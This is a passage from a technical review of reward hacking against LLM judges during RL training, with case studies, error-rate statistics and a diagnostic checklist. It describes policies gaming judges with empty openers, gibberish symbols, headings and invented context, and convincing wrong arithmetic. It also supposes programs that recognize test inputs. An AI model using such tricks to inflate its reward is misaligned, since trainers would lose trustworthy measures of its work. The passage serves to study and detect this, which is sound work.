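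Su measures correctness crudely, by searching each response for the reference text. This misses correct answers that are worded differently, which would make the judge look worse than it is. It also marks a response correct if it mentions the right name but then gives a different one as its answer, and long responses have more chances to do that. Neither problem could easily explain why the trained policy had 40 false positives when the untrained model had one, unless the trained policy had started to paraphrase nearly all of its correct answers. Hand labels for those 40 responses would have settled the question, but Su reports none.

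The training curve peaked near 95%, but the fixed sample gave 31.3%. The standard error for 150 questions is about 4 points, so chance cannot explain the gap. HotpotQA shows a similar gap, 95% against 50.7%. Su calls the fixed sample the cleaner snapshot but does not explain the difference, which might come from a different checkpoint or different sampling settings. Both measurements show inflation, so the exploit is not in doubt, but 95% is not a reliable measure of its size.

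Su then ran the same judge five times on the same responses. The acceptance rate on SimpleQA averaged 33.1% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and the judge gave 95% to 97% of the items on the two benchmarks the same grade every time. The judge's errors on these responses were therefore consistent and not due to chance.

On HotpotQA, 59% of the run's responses contained headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%. To test whether the formatting was responsible, Su asked GPT-4o to add headings and bullet points to responses without changing the answers, then had them judged again. On SimpleQA, the untrained model's acceptance rate rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, and two policies from the sweep that had behaved normally gained 11.3 and 12.0 points. A different reformatting model produced gains of 14.7 and 17.3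 points for the two it was tried on.

A strong model that rewrites a weak model's answer may also correct it, and Su does not report how many of the rewritten responses contained the reference answer. Some of the gain may therefore reflect corrected answers. Su argues that reformatting could not help the exploited policy because its responses already had the style the judge accepts most often. That fits three of the four tests, in which the policy's acceptance rate fell by 1.3 to 5.3 points, but in the fourth it rose by 10.0 points.

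None of the other 15 runs showed the jump. Four of them trained only on mathematics with a checkable answer and had no judge to exploit, so the exploit appeared in one of the 12 runs that trained against GPT-4o. Su later switched to a five-line grading prompt and has not seen the problem in any of the many runs since. The shorter prompt may be the reason, but the old prompt failed in only one run out of 12, so the later runs are weak evidence that the new one is better.

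### Wrong answers that convince other judges

Zhou studied a policy whose errors have no countable marker such as headings or bullet points. The study used a purpose-built design called a hidden-anchor audit, which uses the known answers only for measurement. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B answered GSM8K problems and then judged its own answers without a reference.

The training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 training problems, and Zhou paired an answer that the model had accepted with one that it had rejected. The main experiment had two rounds with three random seeds. Zhou deliberately held the model's accuracy near 20%, by switching off its reasoning mode and requiring a fixed reply format, so that it would produce many wrong answers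 that the judge might accept. This makes the setting artificial, since the same model solves most of these problems with reasoning on.

On the full test set of 1,319 problems, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The final gap between the two was 0.735. About two thirds of it existed before training, because the judge already accepted 65% of wrong answers, and training added roughly 0.23.

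Because one model both wrote and judged the answers, the rise could have come from more convincing answers or from a judge that became more lenient as its weights changed. Zhou separated these causes by freezing the original judge and having it score the new answers. Its false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89 for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 0.44 to 0.93 for an 8-billion one, and from 0.60 to 0.89 for a 14-billion one. Since this judge was fixed, the increases came from changes in the answers. The newly accepted answers were shorter on average than before and cleanly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

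A control run suggests that the judge's reward widened the gap. When Zhou rewarded exact match instead, with the same data and DPO procedure, accuracy rose by 0.03 and the gap barely changed, so preference training alone does not inflate the judge's scores.

Zhou next gave the answers to judges that had played no part in the training:

| Judge | False-positive rate, before and after | Youden index, before and after |
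|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 0.65 → 0.91 | 0.31 → 0.06 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.57 → 0.77 | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.76 → 0.92 | 0.21 → 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.57 | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| All three families must accept | 0.44 → 0.55 | 0.31 → 0.09 |

These figures come from one seed. The errors carried over to every judge, to different degrees. Llama's false-positive rate rose by 9 points, about a third of the rise for the policy's own judge. More than half of the fall in Llama's Youden index came from its accepting fewer correct answers after training (65%, down from 75%).

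The strict panel, which required agreement among three model families, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in this seed and 65% on average over three seeds. If the judges' mistakes were independent, it would have accepted 47% in this seed. When Zhou used the panel as the training reward, the panel's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73%, and the share of wrong answers accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%. A second judge is thus a poor substitute for an answer key, because both judges tend to accept the same wrong answers from the policy.

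When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, using 256 test problems, exploitation appeared in three of five seeds. In those three, the acceptance rate rose by 0.16 to 0.21, and the false-positive rate rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82. In the other two, the acceptance rate stayed level or fell slightly. Accuracy did not change significantly in any seed. In the three exploited seeds, the share of outputs cut off at the length limit also rose, from 14% to at least 40%. Qwen's exploit had instead made the accepted errors shorter, so the same training setup can lead to visibly different behavior.

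### How much the gap can grow

Zhou reports how close the gap came to its upper limit, 1 − accuracy, in each setting. With reasoning suppressed, the gap reached 0.735 of a possible 0.791 for the 4-billion-parameter model. With reasoning allowed, on a variant of the same problem type, the model's accuracy started at 0.84 and the gap reached only 0.086 of a possible 0.164. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accuracy started at 0.89 and the gap was slightly negative.

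The limit follows from the definition of the gap, although Zhou presents it as a falsifiable prediction. The experiments also show that accuracy stayed flat while the gap approached the limit. With reasoning allowed, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, despite the small gap.

A policy can also appear to exploit its judge before any training. Zhou sampled 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems from an untrained model, then used the same model as a judge to select the best one. The gap between judged and tested correctness was 0.588 for the selected programs, compared with 0.20 for a single random program, while the share that passed the tests rose only from 0.27 to 0.29. The untrained model was already producing wrong programs that the judge rated highly, so selection alone could widen the gap, and training can start from the same kind of programs.

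### Making the judge answer first

Zhou also looked for a judge that would reject these answers. When told to solve the problem itself before scoring, the judge still had a false-positive rate of 0.719 on the exploited answers. Zhou then required the judge to write its own final answer first, with the policy's answer still in view, and accepted the policy's answer only if the two matched. This lowered the false-positive rate to 0.012, or about one wrong answer accepted in a sample of 128 problems.

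If the judge works out its answer independently, a wrong answer passes only when the judge makes the same mistake, so the false-positive rate cannot exceed the judge's error rate. The judge solved about 93% of the problems, so the false-positive rate should have been at most about 0.07, but it was 0.719, about ten times higher. Zhou concludes that the judge that was only told to solve the problem had based its answer partly on the policy's.

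This conclusion may be right, but the comparison changes more than one thing. The answer-first version also replaces the judge's score with a strict match, so the judge can no longer accept an answer that merely looks good. Computation may also matter, because in the Gemma experiment the judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge had 256.

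The version of the judge that solved the problem blind accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three seeds when it was used as the training reward. The policy did not exploit the judge, but it also learned little, as its accuracy stayed essentially flat.

The method depends on a judge that can solve the problems. On the coding task, having the judge answer first reduced the gap among selected programs from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge whose own solutions were mostly wrong. In the main experiment the judge could reason and the policy could not, which is unusually favorable. If both could reason equally well, they would probably fail on many of the same problems and make matching mistakes more often.

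Zhou's finding is compatible with that of Zhao and colleagues, though the two appear to conflict because Zhao and colleagues suspected that judges accept empty responses when they solve the problem themselves. A judge that solves the problem and compares only its own solution with the reference ignores the response. Zhou's procedure requires the judge to include the policy's answer in the comparison, so an empty opener would fail.

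### How the runs compare

| Run | Did the judge see the reference? | Onset | What the judge rewarded | Judge's verdict against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | Sudden, early in training | Empty openers | About 90% accepted, none with an answer |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes | Sudden, near step 450 | Single symbols and gibberish | Gap of about 0.2 in the science run |
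| Su | Yes | Sudden, near step 400 | Headings, bullets and invented context | 31.3% accepted, 6.7% with the reference |
| Zhou | No | Within two rounds of DPO | Plausible wrong arithmetic | 94% accepted, 20% correct |

In three of the four cases, the judge was exploited even though it was shown the right answer. Having the answer may have affected the form of the exploitation. Surface features led the judges with a reference to skip or botch the comparison, while the judge without one accepted substantive errors. Four cases are too few to establish this, particularly as Zhou's setup differs from the others in its algorithm and its suppressed reasoning.

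How much the answer check adds depends on the form of the exploit. A plot of response length would catch the collapse onto openers, and a search for headings would flag Su's policy once someone knew to look for them. Zhou's policy produced no surface pattern to search for, and a second judge would often have approved the same errors. Of these signals, only the comparison with known answers would have worked in all four cases.

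The way GRPO assigns credit probably explains the sudden onsets. As long as no response in a group triggers the judge's flaw, nothing reinforces the trick. When one response in a group of eight triggers it and the judge rejects the rest, that response gets an advantage of +2.65. The trick then appears in more groups, which reinforces it further. If this is right, 400 steps without an onset are no evidence that the judge is safe. Zhou's experiment cannot test this explanation because Zhou measured only between rounds.

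Whether a policy finds the trick seems to depend partly on luck. Policies found it in three of Zhou's five Gemma seeds and in one of Su's 12 judged runs. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment in which five of ten seeds collapsed against a yes-or-no judge, mostly onto empty outputs. Of the 46 studies in their survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. All four experiments here do too, so these frequencies may not carry over to other model families.

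In each of these cases, a large rise in the disagreement accompanied exploitation. This supports the diagnostic less than it seems to, because researchers wrote up these runs after noticing that something had gone wrong. They would rarely publish a run in which the disagreement rose for a harmless reason. The normal runs add little evidence, because researchers mostly classified them as normal when the judge scores or the disagreement itself stayed flat. The best independent evidence comes from signals outside the comparison, such as the benchmark scores in Huang and colleagues' runs and the cut-off outputs in Zhou's Gemma seeds, which changed when the disagreement rose and stayed steadier when it did not.

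## Other reasons the disagreement rises, and how to tell them apart

A judge's error rates can rise even when the policy has learned nothing about the judge. The policy may now be failing on different prompts, its mistakes may have become harder to spot, or the answer check may be marking correct answers as wrong. The log, some extra judging and a few hours of reading are enough to test most of these causes, but one requires a second training run.

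### A different mix of failures

Suppose a judge accepts 10% of the wrong answers to easy prompts and 40% of the wrong answers to hard ones. Early in training, half of the policy's wrong answers are to hard prompts. The policy then learns to solve most of the easy prompts, so 90% of the remaining wrong answers are to hard ones. The false-positive rate rises from 25% to 37%, although neither of the two underlying rates has changed. With 1,000 responses to each kind of prompt, the invented counts are:

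| | Wrong, easy prompts | Wrong, hard prompts | Wrong but accepted | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 600 | 600 | 60 + 240 = 300 | 25% |
| Late | 60 | 540 | 6 + 216 = 222 | 37% |

Accuracy has risen from 40% to 70%, and the judge accepts fewer wrong answers in total than before. If it also accepts every correct answer, the gap between its acceptance rate and true accuracy falls from 15 points to 11, while the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts) rises.

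The test is to compare error rates within groups of prompts that stay fixed. Before training, the trainer samples the starting policy several times on each prompt and sorts the prompts into strata by how often it succeeds. If $f_s$ is the false-positive rate in stratum s, and $w_s$ is that stratum's share of the wrong answers at the start, the adjusted rate is

$$f_{\text{adj}} = \sum_s w_s f_s$$

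The weights are fixed, so the result changes only if the rate inside a stratum changes. In the example, the result is 25% both times. Exploitation would raise the rates inside the strata, though perhaps not in all of them at once. A policy that cannot solve the hard prompts has the most to gain from fooling the judge on those prompts, so the separate rates are worth plotting too.

Test quality matters as well as difficulty. In Zhang's coding experiment, 77 of the 250 training tasks had tests that were known before training to let faulty programs through. On those tasks, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the larger set of tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. A small change in the share of rewarded programs that come from those 77 tasks would therefore change the overall failure rate a good deal. Strata can also be too coarse, because the prompts that remain unsolved in a stratum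 are usually its hardest. Zhang therefore also estimated the trend within individual tasks, and it stayed flat.

Real judges may not behave like the one in the example. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the Zhou of the self-judging experiments), 15 models judged one another's solutions without seeing the reference answers. On harder problems the judges rejected more correct answers, but their acceptance of wrong answers showed no clear trend. The mix of prompts may therefore affect the false-negative rate more than the false-positive rate. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, which fails when the problem is too hard for them. In the hard set, the judge had made a mistake in its own solution in 39.1% of false rejections.

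Gupta and Joshi cite the same study's finding that judges rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Suppose all correct answers came from those two quarters, and the hardest quarter's share of them rose from 10% to 30%. The false-negative rate would rise from about 5% to 15% only because the policy had learned to solve harder problems.

### More convincing errors from a stronger policy

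Fixed strata do not help if the policy's mistakes on the same problems become harder to spot. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that one of their judges, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 32% of the wrong mathematical solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. They compared only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once, so a different mix of problems cannot explain much of the difference.

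They found the same pattern for nearly all judges and in all three domains they tested: mathematics, general knowledge, and natural language reasoning. Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make other surface errors. Strong models made a mistake early, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it.

Newer judges have similar trouble. Zhang had two 2026 models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, read programs that had passed a small test suite and pick out those that would fail a larger one. Their AUCs were 0.894 and 0.786 on programs written by a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, but only 0.617 and 0.639 on programs they had written themselves. They did no better on each other's programs, which suggests that the errors are harder to detect, not that the models favor their own work. However, most of the faulty programs had no correct counterpart for the same task,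 so the AUCs may partly reflect which tasks have weak tests.

No one had trained the models in either study against these judges, so the higher false-positive rates are not exploitation as defined here. (Developers often tune models on human or model preferences before release, which may have taught these models to sound convincing in general.) A trainer who sees a rate rise from 32% to 83% during a run therefore cannot conclude from that alone that the policy is gaming the judge.

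The remedy depends on the cause, even though a wrong answer that the judge accepts earns the same reward either way. If the judge's reward is driving the rise, reducing its weight should slow the rise. If the policy is simply becoming more capable, the rise will continue under any reward that improves the policy, and the trainer needs a better judge. Growing capability can also lead to a reward-driven rise, because once convincing errors earn a high reward, GRPO makes them more common.

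The most direct way to separate reward hacking from the other causes is a control run trained only on the answer check. It uses the same starting model and prompts, and the judge scores its responses without affecting the reward. Suppose the false-positive rate starts at 20% and ends at 50% in the main run and 30% in the control. About 10 points of the rise would have happened anyway, and the other 20 come from rewarding the judge's score. The two policies should be compared at equal accuracy rather than equal training steps, because the more accurate one may make more convincing errors. Each run also needs several seeds, since exploitation often appears in only some of them.

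*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward is meant to reflect human approval. This training made human evaluators accept many more wrong answers and programs without making the model better at the task. A comparison model trained on the true reward became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when it was wrong. Most of the rise in disagreement in this study therefore came from the flawed reward.

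Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* that evaluators can also get worse when their approval plays no part in training. They rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems, then gave human contractors 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was right. The contractors became noticeably slower and less accurate as training went on, especially on questions that the model could not reliably solve. The model had begun to solve each question in several ways, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible. The contractors were confused rather than persuaded. Their overall accuracy does not show whether they accepted more wrong solutions or rejected more correct ones. A language model with no time limit might judge the solutions more accurately.

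The gap stayed flat in Zhou's exact-match control, which suggests that the judge's reward caused the gap to grow in that experiment. But the control policy's accuracy rose by only three points, which is too little to show whether the gap would stay flat for a much stronger policy.

### Answer checks that reject correct answers

Answer checks often reject correct answers, and when the judge accepts one of these, the log records a false positive for the judge. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 226,000 responses to mathematics problems, all marked wrong by a widely used rule-based checker, and had two language models grade them again. Both models judged 87,000 of the responses, or 38.5%, to be correct. Xu and colleagues read 200 of these and found that the models had misjudged only one. A perfect judge scoring the same 226,000 responses would therefore have had a measured false-positive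 rate of about 38.5%.

The most common cause was ordinary language in the response or the reference answer. Formatting came next, followed by differences in notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other. The rate also depended on the source of the problems and exceeded 50% for a set of Chinese school problems.

The way the trainer sets up the checker can also affect disagreement. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. The audit also found a checker that wrongly accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger. If a judge rejects such an answer, the rejection is wrongly counted as a false negative.

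A constant defect in the answer check can still produce a rising disagreement. Suppose the check rejects 3% of correct answers, and the judge accepts every correct answer and 20% of the wrong ones. As the policy improves, real mistakes become rarer, so the check's errors make up more of what the log calls wrong. For 1,000 responses:

| Accuracy | Really wrong | Correct but marked wrong | Accepted by the judge, of all marked wrong | Measured false-positive rate |
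|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 600 | 12 | 132 of 612 | 22% |
| 90% | 100 | 27 | 47 of 127 | 37% |

The measured rate rises by 15 points although neither the judge nor the check has changed. At 90% accuracy, 27 of the 47 apparent false positives are the check's mistakes.

The defect can also grow when the policy changes how it writes answers. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) reports a checker that failed to remove a typeset degree mark, so it rejected 62° when the reference was 62. Fixing this changed only 237 of 57,600 verdicts, all from incorrect to correct. But a policy can adopt or drop the degree mark during training, so the bug can affect the trained policy and the starting one differently.

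Xu and colleagues found that during GRPO training, the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of all responses on average. By the end, 47% to 51% of the training prompts had had at least one response wrongly rejected. That share is cumulative and cannot fall, so its growth does not show that the checker was getting worse. The 20% is probably higher than in a typical run, because Xu and colleagues selected hard questions partly by how often the models had passed them. If a checker scored those attempts, problems whose answers it could not parse would have looked hard.

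To test for errors in the correctness check, a reader can re-verify a sample of disagreements by hand. The sample might include 100 responses that the judge accepted but the check marked wrong from an early checkpoint and 100 from a late one, mixed together so the reader doesn't know which checkpoint each came from. If the share that turns out to be correct is higher for the late checkpoint, errors in the check explain some of the rise. With 100 responses per checkpoint, each share has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so this test will find a large problem but not a small one.

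Careful labeling takes longer than it might seem. In a first blind audit by Zhang, 8 of 24 verdicts depended on quirks of the test suites. Zhang then examined every rewarded program that had failed the larger set of tests. The share confirmed as wrong fell from 68.8% to 59.9% and then to 47.6% as closer inspection revealed more defects in the tests. A quick check against the reference answer would probably have given a figure near 68.8%. Labelers should work out the answer themselves and consider whether the reference is wrong.

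### Correct answers that the judge is right to reject

The log also records a false negative when a judge that scores reasoning rightly rejects a correct answer because its reasoning is unsound. Mang and colleagues call such solutions false positives because they earn full reward from the answer check.

Some of these flaws are more serious than others. Mang and colleagues had four annotators sort the flaws in a model's correct solutions into six types:

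| Flaw | Example or description | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked precondition | Dividing by x without ruling out x = 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalizing from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming a rule for all n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing down the right answer with no derivation | 21 |
| Unproven assumption | Treating a triangle as equilateral without a reason | 18 |
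| Harmless error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

A judge should give little credit for a miracle step, but rejecting a whole solution over a harmless sign error seems too strict. The false-negative rate therefore depends on how strict the rubric is as well as how good the judge is.

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a strong model to check three other models' solutions that had correct answers, and found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of them. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward for correct answers. Its accuracy rose steadily, while the flawed share of its correct solutions stayed near 30%. A judge that rejected exactly those flawed solutions would have a false-negative rate of about 30% throughout training. A high rate can therefore reflect real flaws in reasoning, but a rise above the starting level needs another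 explanation.

The disagreement may also rise because the policy's correct answers come from a harder mix of prompts. Ding and colleagues found the most flawed solutions on problems that the model rarely solved, so a policy that begins to get hard problems right may produce more flawed solutions. The judge may also be too critical. When Ding and colleagues tested existing models as judges on solutions with correct answers, many caught most of the flawed solutions but also flagged sound ones, often for minor issues such as an unsimplified fraction. Mang and colleagues add that a fixed judge may undervalue valid methods it has not seen before, which would become more common as the policy improves.

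To tell these apart, a reader can sample correct answers that the judge rejected and check the error cited in each rejection. The error may be real and serious, real but trivial, or not an error at all. Only the last two count against the judge. If the judge gives a graded score, the most useful solutions to read are those in the middle of the range. For the rubric judge that Mang and colleagues trained, 98.2% of the correct answers that scored 0 out of 10 had flawed reasoning, compared with 17.6% of those that scored 10.

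When the judge is right, removing the disagreement would discard useful information. In a preliminary experiment, Ding and colleagues gave correct answers with flawed reasoning the same negative reward as wrong answers. The policy improved more slowly at first than one trained on answers alone, but ended with clearly better results on a 2024 competition set. The early delay makes sense if flawed solutions help a weak model learn to produce correct ones.

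### Wrong answers that earn reward without measurable harm

Even when the accepted answers are wrong, they may not damage the policy. The best evidence is Zhang's main experiment, which compared two versions of the same GRPO run. Both trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model for 400 steps on the same 250 tasks with the same five seeds. One based the reward on the tasks' few original tests, and the other used the larger set. Zhang fixed the main comparison and the criterion for harm in advance.

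Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the weak tests than with the strong ones. On 292 tasks that neither policy had trained on, the policy trained with the strong tests scored only 0.20 points better. The 90% confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.74, so the true difference could be zero.

Several features of the experiment help explain why the errors did so little harm. The closer audit found that about half of the apparently wrong programs were correct. When a wrong program and a correct one for the same task both passed the weak tests, GRPO gave them the same advantage, so training did not favor the wrong one. The errors also varied. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so training had no single trick to reinforce.

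The policy had not learned the wrong programs from the weak tests either. Zhang sampled fresh programs from three untrained models to check for 11 recurring errors. For nine of them, the wrong result was at least as common among the untrained models' accepted failures as among the trained models'. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger tests also did not grow over the run. Zhang extended training to 800 steps in two other model families and again found no growth, although one of those experiments could easily have missed a moderate rise.

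In this experiment, the gap between reward and correctness showed that the reward overstated the policy's performance on the training tasks, but only a measurement on held-out tasks could show whether the policy had become worse. The level of disagreement was also a poor guide to exploitation, because it was high from the first step and stayed high.

The result offers little reassurance about judges, because a hole in one task's tests can be used only on that task, whereas an empty opener or a lone brace can fool a judge on thousands of prompts. Training on one prompt then makes the trick more likely on all the others. Gupta and Joshi similarly distinguish, across the studies they survey, between errors that a policy can learn to trigger, which cause plateaus or collapse, and errors it cannot trigger, which do limited damage.

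The experiment was also small. Training improved the policies by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out tasks from the same benchmark, and by less on a second benchmark. The data barely rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be about a third of the average gain. On the held-out tasks with weak tests, the policy trained on weak tests did 1.6 points worse. A second model family showed the opposite effect, so the difference may be due to chance.

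### An order for the checks

It helps to read a few current responses as soon as the disagreement rises, because a collapse onto empty openers is immediately obvious. If nothing stands out, the order below starts with the checks that take the least work and removes errors that would distort the results of later ones.

1. Recompute both error rates within fixed strata. This needs only the log. If the rise disappears, the mix of prompts caused it.

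2. Audit the labels on early and late disagreements. The false-positive rate should then be recalculated without the answer check's mistakes. For rejected correct answers, the reader also checks whether the judge's criticism is sound.

3. Score old and new responses again with one frozen judge, using the same prompt and threshold. If the old responses now get different scores from those in the log, the judge has changed, perhaps because its provider updated it or someone edited the prompt. Small edits can matter. When Zhou had judges rescore the same 1,920 programs, changing one word to make the instruction lenient instead of strict turned two judges from rejecting too many into accepting far too many. If the rise remains with the judge frozen, as it did in Zhou's main experiment, the responses have changed.

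4. Rewrite the style of the new responses without changing their content. Another model can put them in the plain style of the old ones, and the answer check can then discard any rewrite whose final answer changed. If the judge now accepts fewer wrong answers, the style was earning reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a policy trained on a model that scores reasoning steps, where 43% of the gain in reward vanished when the responses were rephrased. Su's test worked in the other direction, by adding headings to ordinary responses. If rewriting makes no difference, the judge is probably accepting the errors themselves.

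5. Ask a second judge from another model family. If it rejects what the first judge accepts, the flaw is probably specific to the first. If it agrees, that is only weak evidence in the first judge's favor. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. A larger judge may not help either, since Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o was little better than a judge with 7 billion parameters at filtering the solutions of strong models. A judge that must write its own answer first, as in Zhou's experiment, is a better choice if it can solve the problems.

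6. Read accepted wrong answers from early and late checkpoints side by side, looking for features that recur. The trainer can then count each feature across the whole log. The strongest sign of exploitation is a feature that was rare in the starting policy, spreads across unrelated prompts and raises the judge's score when someone adds it to other responses.

Suppose the false-positive rate rises from 20% to 45% during training. Fixing the strata lowers the late figure to 38%. The label audit then lowers the early figure to 18% and the late one to 30%, leaving a 12-point rise. Rescoring with a frozen judge gives the same numbers, so the judge has not changed. After the style rewrite, the late figure falls to 22%. Eight of the 12 points therefore depend on style, which suggests exploitation, and the other four could be more convincing mistakes. The control run can test both readings, because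 a policy trained only on the answer check may also change its style. It takes as much compute as a full run, so it is worth doing only when the remaining rise is large enough to affect what the trainer does next.

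## Exploitation that answer checks miss, and substitutes where no answer exists

The measurements described so far require prompts with known answers and an answer check that the policy has not learned to exploit. Many training prompts have no known answer. Even when a prompt has one, the judge scores more than correctness, so a policy can exploit the judge without changing either error rate.

### What the error rates leave out

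Suppose a training set mixes mathematics problems with requests for medical advice, which only the judge scores. The policy can tell them apart by their wording, so it can learn to solve the problems properly and to pad the advice with whatever the judge overrates. The judge's false-positive rate on mathematics could stay at 10% while the policy increasingly exploited the judge on medical requests. This is an inference from how the reward works, and none of the five studies discussed below tests it.

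Those studies also don't measure whether a judge's errors on checkable tasks predict its errors on open-ended ones. The nearest evidence compares two open-ended domains. Mahmoud and colleagues tested seven candidate judges on medical and science rubrics, using the verdicts of a panel of stronger models as the reference. The candidates ranked in almost the same order in both domains, but their error rates changed by different amounts. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria in medicine and 19.8% in science, while GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited 4.8% and 5.5%. An error rate measured on mathematics may therefore help a trainer choose between judges, but it is probably a poor estimate of how often the chosen judge will be wrong about medical advice.

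Answer checks also miss cases where the judge overrates a correct answer, because neither error rate changes. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from physiology, where the rubric requires the right choice, motilin, and a mention of the migrating motor complex. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave 2.63 out of 5 to a response that chose motilin but never mentioned the complex, while GPT-4o-mini gave it 4.00. A log of the kind described earlier would count the 4.00 as a correct answer rightly accepted.

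Such inflation matters more as the policy improves. When every response in a group is correct, the answer check gives them all the same reward, so only the judge's scores rank them. If three of four correct responses have a judge score of 0.5 and the fourth ends by praising itself and scores 0.9, the reward mix from the first section gives the fourth an advantage of +1.73. The only correct answer in a group of four gets the same advantage from the answer check alone. If the policy has the same accuracy on every prompt and its answers are independent, fewer than 2% of groups of eight are entirely correct at 60% accuracy, but 43% are at 90%. Higher accuracy also leaves fewer wrong answers for measuring the judge's false-positive rate.

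A trainer can plot the judge's average score on correct responses. A rise may reflect better reasoning, so the style rewrite from the previous section is worth running on these responses too.

The policy could also game the answer check. A program might recognize the test inputs and print the expected outputs, or a response might list several answers so that a loose checker finds the right one. If the judge also accepts such a response, the log records agreement. If the judge rejects it, the log records a false negative, so a false-negative rate that rises for this reason means the check is failing and the judge is right. These cases are hypothetical, but they show why an audit should also cover agreements. Even if a review of 100 random responses accepted by both the judge and the check found nothing wrong, the true rate of exploitation among such responses could still be about 3%.

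### A panel of stronger judges

Mahmoud and colleagues used their panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as a substitute for an answer key. The panel never affected the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each domain, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

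Every 25 steps, the policy answered 300 held-out prompts, and the training judge and the panel each marked every criterion. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejects:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum w\,N_t\,U_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

The sums run over all criteria of all 300 prompts, and w is a criterion's weight. $N_t$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at checkpoint t but did not at the previous one. $U_t$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If the training judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. A criterion that splits the panel does not count as wrong, which keeps the rate low.

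| Run | Exploitation rate | Upward trend |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 39% → 65% | Yes |
| Science, weak judge | 63% → 75% | Yes |
| Medicine, strong judge | 15% to 21% throughout | No |
| Science, strong judge | 19% to 28% throughout | No |

Under the weak judge, the training score kept rising while the panel's score leveled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36. The medical result also held for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, which started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points, so the problem is not limited to small models.

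HealthBench results, graded by GPT-4.1, support the panel's account. The score of the policy trained on the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say the policy lost a quarter of its gain, but the loss is about a fifth by their published scores. The policy trained on the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

The starting levels of 39% and 63% probably reflect ordinary judge errors, since the policy had barely begun training. Only the rise could indicate exploitation, and the rate can also rise without any increase in wrong credits. Suppose the judge newly credits 100 criteria early in training and the panel rejects 39. Later, the policy has fewer real gains left to make, so the judge newly credits only 60 criteria, and the panel again rejects 39. The rate has risen from 39% to 65%, but the number of wrong credits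 is unchanged. This may explain some of the measured rise, because the panel's score did level off, but probably not all of it, since Mahmoud and colleagues also report that training produced more wrong credits. Trainers who use this measure should plot the counts next to the rate.

Language models sorted the 53,447 wrong credits from all four runs by cause. In 36.0%, the judge accepted part of a compound requirement, for instance two examples where the criterion asked for three. In 34.6%, it credited something the response only implied or left out, such as the reason for a recommendation. In the other 29.4%, it accepted a related concept, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. If the models' sorting is reliable, a stronger judge seems to make fewer of the same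 mistakes.

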